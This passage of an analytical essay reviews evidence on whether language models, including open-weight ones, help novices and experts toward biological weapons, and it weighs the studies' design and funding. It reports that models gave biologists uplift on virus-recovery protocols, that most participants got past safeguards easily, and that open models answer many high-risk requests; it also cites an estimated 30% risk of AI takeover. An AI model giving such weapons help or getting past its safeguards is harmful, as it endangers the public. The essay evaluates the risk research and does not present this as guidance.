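Open Philanthropy also funded Montague (2023), *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, which reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Montague argued that a newly designed agent could cause a global catastrophe only if it spread well in the real world, and that nobody can calculate how well it would spread from its design. Its makers would need many rounds of expensive testing, which lone attackers and very small groups could not afford. AI would not remove this obstacle, which is a lack of data about the world. Montague therefore expected little from controls on access, such as screening DNA orders, and wanted intelligence agencies to look for the large programmes needed for such testing. He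 thanked Esvelt for "numerous stimulating and cordial disagreements".

A commenter offered Montague's paper as evidence that Open Philanthropy had not simply bought a conclusion, and complained that the post had not cited it. But 1a3orn had almost certainly praised the same paper, without naming the researcher, for arguing that development is a far bigger obstacle than knowledge. Montague's paper makes that argument, and Montague worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, as did the researcher 1a3orn described.

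The grant is evidence against the more sinister of 1a3orn's two explanations, that the funder wanted only support for a ban. The forums' neglect of the paper fits the complaint about deference. But Montague doesn't refute the hackathon paper, because his argument is about new agents and the hackathon concerned a known virus. He considered known agents significantly less dangerous because doctors and governments would recognise them and know how to respond. This is presumably one of his disagreements with Esvelt.

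### Esvelt's own account

In May 2025, Esvelt set out his position for the California State Assembly in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*. He wrote that the objection that experiments had found little uplift was "(arguably) true" in early 2024, but that models had since improved and could now search the web. He thought misuse was probably still limited because models made too many errors and people were not yet skilled at getting useful information out of them. People could become more skilled with practice even if nobody released a better model.

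He described the hackathon as having no internet-only control and being "intended to assess uncensored models". This is the first of Kaufman's two claims, and it is a reasonable defence of the design. But it is narrower than the question in the paper's title, which is whether releasing weights will "grant widespread access to pandemic agents".

If progress continued at the same rate, Esvelt expected substantial uplift within one to three years, between May 2026 and May 2028. He also reported that a model had, for the first time, given him a dangerous idea that depended on biology he hadn't known. He withheld the details, so outsiders can't judge the idea. If he is right, the danger would come from what a model can add to an expert's knowledge. This is different from helping a novice, and the 2023 experiments did not examine it.

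He suggested fairly modest policies, namely protection for whistleblowers, compulsory safety tests with redacted public reports, and liability, and said the rules could apply only to large companies. He listed not releasing a model as the most burdensome of the technical options. He thought developers would be unlikely to agree to it without strong evidence of catastrophic harm, and that giving them that evidence would almost certainly mean revealing how to cause the harm. He was more pessimistic about open weights, and saw no foreseeable solution to the security problems of sharing them once models can give world-leading scientific advice.

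Esvelt next reached a large audience in April 2026, through The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. He and other scientists had given the newspaper more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed making or using biological weapons. His included exchanges with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Esvelt, who has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic, said companies should withhold much more biological information and share it only with approved users. The article also described a 2023 demonstration in which ChatGPT helped him work out how to assemble a dangerous pathogen and a colleague carried a box of the unassembled components into a White House meeting.

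The companies' objections were similar to 1a3orn's. Google said its experts had found the information in Esvelt's chats to be publicly available and harmless. OpenAI said one of his examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm, and Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. The companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but the transcripts have the same weaknesses as the classroom exercise. They offer no comparison with a search engine, and Esvelt's came from closed models.

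The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven outside experts. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, compared a virus to a Swiss watch that an amateur could not take apart and reassemble, but he too worried about experienced people using AI. Kuhn and Palacios were therefore less concerned about novices, who had been the main subject of the argument in 2023.

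### How hard is laboratory work?

Palacios's watch is a version of the argument from tacit knowledge, meaning practical laboratory skill that is hard to convey in writing. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes. She argues in Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* that forecasts about new technologies ignore the difficulties people face in using them.

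In October 2026, SecureBio published a reply to this kind of argument, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak. They complain that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn the basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it, while learning to carry out a whole procedure and recognise the common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years by their estimate, and they accept that this kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices. But they hold that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

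This is a change of emphasis for SecureBio, since Esvelt and colleagues had told NIST in 2024 that practical laboratory skills remained a barrier. If hundreds of thousands of people already have the necessary skills, something else must explain why attacks are so rare. A model could matter a great deal if skilled people lack a particular piece of information, but much less if hardly any of them want to kill people, and showing that laboratory skill is a weak defence doesn't settle which is true. A week later, in SecureBio and RAND's *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans argued that bad advice from models, as well as inexperience, had held back the novices in a 2025 laboratory trial.

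### An estimate of the deaths

Most people in this dispute argued about whether open models would add to the risk without saying by how much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a number in 2025, soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, he estimated that open-weight models with that ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had it.

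An expected number of deaths is an average weighted by probability, so the figure is compatible with no deaths in most years. Greenblatt put the toll of Covid-19 at about 30 million and thought that such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%", meaning 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about a third of a percentage point, unless some of the pandemics were much deadlier than Covid-19. He stressed that the estimate was very uncertain and depended heavily on the number of reasonably competent bioterrorists. One commenter pointed out that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive methods already open to them.

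Greenblatt valued the loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large. He still thought releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. His greatest worry was that far more capable AI systems would take control from humanity, which he thought about 30% likely. He argued that open weights could lower that risk, because they let researchers outside the big companies study how models work and make them safer, and they show the public what AI can do. Even a small reduction in the chance of a takeover could outweigh 100,000 deaths a year.

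He did not campaign for release, because it meant accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he thought people whose main worry was AI takeover should not campaign against release at this level of ability. He expected to change his mind about open weights once models could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help. In the meantime, he wanted developers to leave virology out of the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk to a half or a third of its level. He also wanted much stricter screening of DNA orders and customers, which he thought could remove most of the danger from models at this first threshold.

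The benefit side of Greenblatt's calculation is also open to question. A commenter looked for safety research using the largest open models and found very little, because researchers mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that continued, developers could keep the largest models closed and lose little of the benefit, at least until the small ones became dangerous too.

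## What controlled studies have found since, and who paid for them

In January 2024, about three months after 1a3orn's post, RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment with an internet-only control group, which the hackathon had lacked. Esvelt cited these studies when he conceded that current models did not seem to add much biological risk.

At RAND, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest had small teams plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two LLMs. Graders found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Teams with one model did slightly worse than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other did slightly better. Both models still had their safeguards, and refusals hindered the participants, so the study may understate what an altered open-weight model could do.

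OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, gave them all internet access, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each arm, OpenAI could only have detected a fairly large effect. The two studies are evidence against a dramatic benefit from the chatbots of 2023, but they could easily have missed a modest one.

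### Models against the internet

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models now help novices more than search engines do. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having LLMs and having only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding or design task each, either with LLMs or with only the internet.

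Novices with models got over 17% of the answers right, against about 5% for the control group. This appears in the abstract as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about 0.2 for the group with models and 0.05 for the control group. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. That is still a large effect, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1, which would mean no difference.

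On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with LLMs and 5.1% without. Experts who could use the internet but no LLM averaged 22.2%. The novices with LLMs outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

This is much better evidence on 1a3orn's substitution test than anything available in 2023, because the control group could search the web for hours and still did badly. The control group did score higher on one of the eight sets of problems, a long virology design task, with 58.2% against 53.4% for the group with models. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper on which the task was based, and they suspect this removed the models' advantage because participants no longer had to find the right source. That explanation is only a guess, since they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.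 If it is correct, much of a model's value to a novice lies in finding the relevant paper among millions, which a search engine does poorly for someone who doesn't know the technical terms.

The study has weaknesses. Results on six of the eight sets depend on the same ten people, and some participants had tested language models before, which an ordinary novice would not have done. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The models were closed and had safeguards, but 89.6% of the participants who used them gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards. So in mid-2025, keeping weights private did little to stop people from getting this kind of help.

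Anthropic has since tested people with much more training. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or biodefence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve of them used a version of the model without its safeguards, and six had only the internet. The group with the model wrote significantly better protocols. The average scores appear from the card's chart to be 0.64 of the available points with the model and 0.37 without it.

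None of the protocols was complete. Those written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 of the 18 critical errors the graders had listed, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be notable. The trial shows that a strong model improves an expert's plan, but its control group of six was too small to give more than a rough idea of how much.

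Newer system cards don't change this picture much. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reports that non-experts working on chemical scenarios did significantly better with the model than an internet-only group. In biology, five teams of three non-experts reported moderate to high uplift, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Self-reported uplift is weaker evidence than measured uplift, because people who have just spent hours with a confident assistant may overrate how much it helped.

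The same card describes a harmless exercise in protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using LLMs. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist outscored all three teams with a plant disease specialist. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, with five teams, the specialists scored slightly higher. No team in either round worked without the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate rather than a measurement.

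Biology experts who tried to misuse Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which indicates that it saved them meaningful time. Anthropic concluded that the model can't replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. As a precaution, Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help people with basic technical training produce known kinds. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, objects that the conclusion about new weapons depends mostly on human judgements that may have come from fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry.

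### Knowledge and laboratory skill

None of these trials went beyond written plans. 1a3orn's other test, whether missing knowledge is a significant part of what stops attackers, requires laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory attempting five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Their only training was in safety and how to use an LLM. Staff assessed the work without knowing which group it came from, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

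The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks. Four people with LLMs did so (5.2%), as did five with the internet alone (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The trial's designers had expected success rates of about 40% with LLMs and 19% without. So few people succeeded that the trial had much less power than planned, and the designers calculated afterwards that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

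Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that LLMs make success at a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with LLMs reducing the chance of success by about a quarter, having no effect, or more than doubling it. They put the probability of some benefit at about 85%.

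Other results also suggested a benefit. In the cell-growing task, which had the most successes, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and the LLM group finished about six days sooner. The LLM group also had more people reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. 1a3orn had listed videos among the existing sources that a model would have to beat.

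Rodriguez and colleagues looked at the notebooks and chat transcripts and found that gaps in knowledge, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, held participants back. One of the core tasks was to assemble two pieces of DNA, which requires choosing the right components on a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 LLM users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Many of the 56 had asked for several components, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right components in their last attempt, 29 of those also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

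The success rate among people who had a workable plan was therefore 12 in 29, or 41%. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task, roughly twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, since people who choose the right components may also be more careful in hands-on work. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed, so practical skill clearly mattered too.

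Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. That is reasonable, but better advice helps only if novices can use it correctly, and the gap between models' test scores and novices' results in 2025 was wide. Hong and colleagues suggest one reason for the gap. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

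Even a perfect laboratory trial would not measure the whole risk of an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to get, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. None of the trials measures how many people would attempt an attack. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reviews the field's tests and examines how far their measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

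### The funders

The funding behind these five trials is more varied than the funding behind the work 1a3orn criticised.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Small teams of mixed experience | LLM and internet, or internet only | No significant difference in attack plans | RAND, an Open Philanthropy grantee |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | GPT-4 and internet, or internet only | Small gains, not significant | OpenAI |
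| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | LLMs and internet, or internet only | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17% | Scale AI and SecureBio staff; no grant named |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 18 biologists with PhDs | Model without safeguards, or internet only | Better protocols, none complete | Anthropic |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | LLMs and internet, or internet only | 5.2% and 6.6% completed the core tasks | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation |

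Open Philanthropy had given RAND about $15 million, but that doesn't establish that the money paid for this study, since RAND is a large think tank with many projects and donors. SecureBio is also a grantee, and its staff wrote the paper on novices with staff of Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and testing. The paper names no grant, although Open Philanthropy's support for SecureBio may well have covered some of the salaries.

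Hong and colleagues list three funders for their trial, none of them Open Philanthropy. One, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of leading AI developers, so companies whose models were tested helped pay for the trial. Another, Sentinel Bio, funds biosecurity work, and some of its money may come from other donors. Both had a representative on the advisory board, which advised on the design and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

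RAND's study fits poorly with the suspicion that Open Philanthropy's money reliably produced alarming results. The study by SecureBio and Scale AI fits it better, but Anthropic also found uplift in its own trial. The results correlate more closely with the date and the task than with the funder. Written tests of 2023 models showed little benefit, written tests of 2025 and 2026 models showed a clear one, and the laboratory trial showed a small and uncertain one. With only five studies, this pattern could easily be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if models were improving and laboratory work were hard.

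A null result from a grantee is therefore some evidence, though not strong evidence, against 1a3orn's more sinister explanation, that the funder was paying for a conclusion. Small studies often miss real effects, and a funder can't choose the result of an experiment that has a proper control group. Null results also don't rule out a bias in the questions and researchers that a funder chooses. After the laboratory trial found no significant effect, staff at two grantees, SecureBio and RAND, looked for reasons why it might understate the danger. They found real errors, and their reanalysis is useful. It would also be useful to look for reasons why the study of novices on computer tasks might overstate the danger.

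The people involved also overlap considerably. Hong and colleagues thank Anjali Gopal, who was first author on the hackathon paper and had since moved to Anthropic, for help with the trial. Lennart Justen, who co-wrote that paper, sat on a committee that decided which participants had attended enough to count in a secondary analysis. Both had argued in 2023 that models would spread access to pandemic agents, and both helped with a trial whose main result gave that claim little support. This is evidence of their good faith, but the overlap also means that a fairly small group is still producing much of the evidence.

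### Open-weight models in 2026

Almost all of these experiments used closed models, while the original argument was about open ones. How much the results apply to open models depends on how far those models lag behind closed ones.

In August 2025, OpenAI found that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, estimated that closed models were less than a year ahead of open-weight models on prominent benchmarks, most of which are unrelated to biology.

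The most detailed recent figures come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the American company Reflection AI published in November with its first open-weight model. The company ran 13 open-weight models on SecureBio's tests. On one of these tests, about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 scored between 48% and 61%, compared with an expert reference score of 31%. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the closed models of mid-2025 averaged 41% on their own on an earlier version of that test. Anyone can now download a model that can probably answer such questions at least as well as the models that helped the novices in that study.

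On the virology test, the best open model scored 56%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the open models answered only the questions without images. The test may also no longer distinguish between the strongest models, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 have all scored between 56% and 59%. Nobody has published a comparison of open and closed models on the harder task of helping a person through a long project, where a gap could remain.

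Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which twenty novices without a technical education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Seventeen of the twenty scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift.

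The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no internet-only group. It does show that most novices made no progress with either model in five hours, though earlier trials allowed much more time. Reflection AI describes the version of Beam it tested as a pre-launch checkpoint and doesn't say that it removed the safeguards. This matters because Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests in a separate test. Only two of the other twelve models refused more than 36%, so someone with bad intentions would often get an answer from most open-weight models without altering them.

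Reflection AI chose this comparison because it defines marginal risk by whether a release adds to what comparable open-weight models already offer, and it finds that Beam adds nothing material. This test makes sense for a company deciding whether to publish one more model, since withholding it would achieve little. But if every developer uses it, each new model only has to be about as dangerous as the last to pass, and the general level of danger can rise a long way without any release seeming to matter. The 2023 argument was instead about risk compared with the internet without AI.

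None of the trials described here gave people an open-weight model with its safeguards removed and compared them with an internet-only group. The closest are the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and Anthropic's trial with biologists, which both used closed models with some or all protections switched off. An altered open model of equal ability should help about as much, but that is an inference from test scores, which the laboratory trial showed can be poor predictors of what people manage to do.
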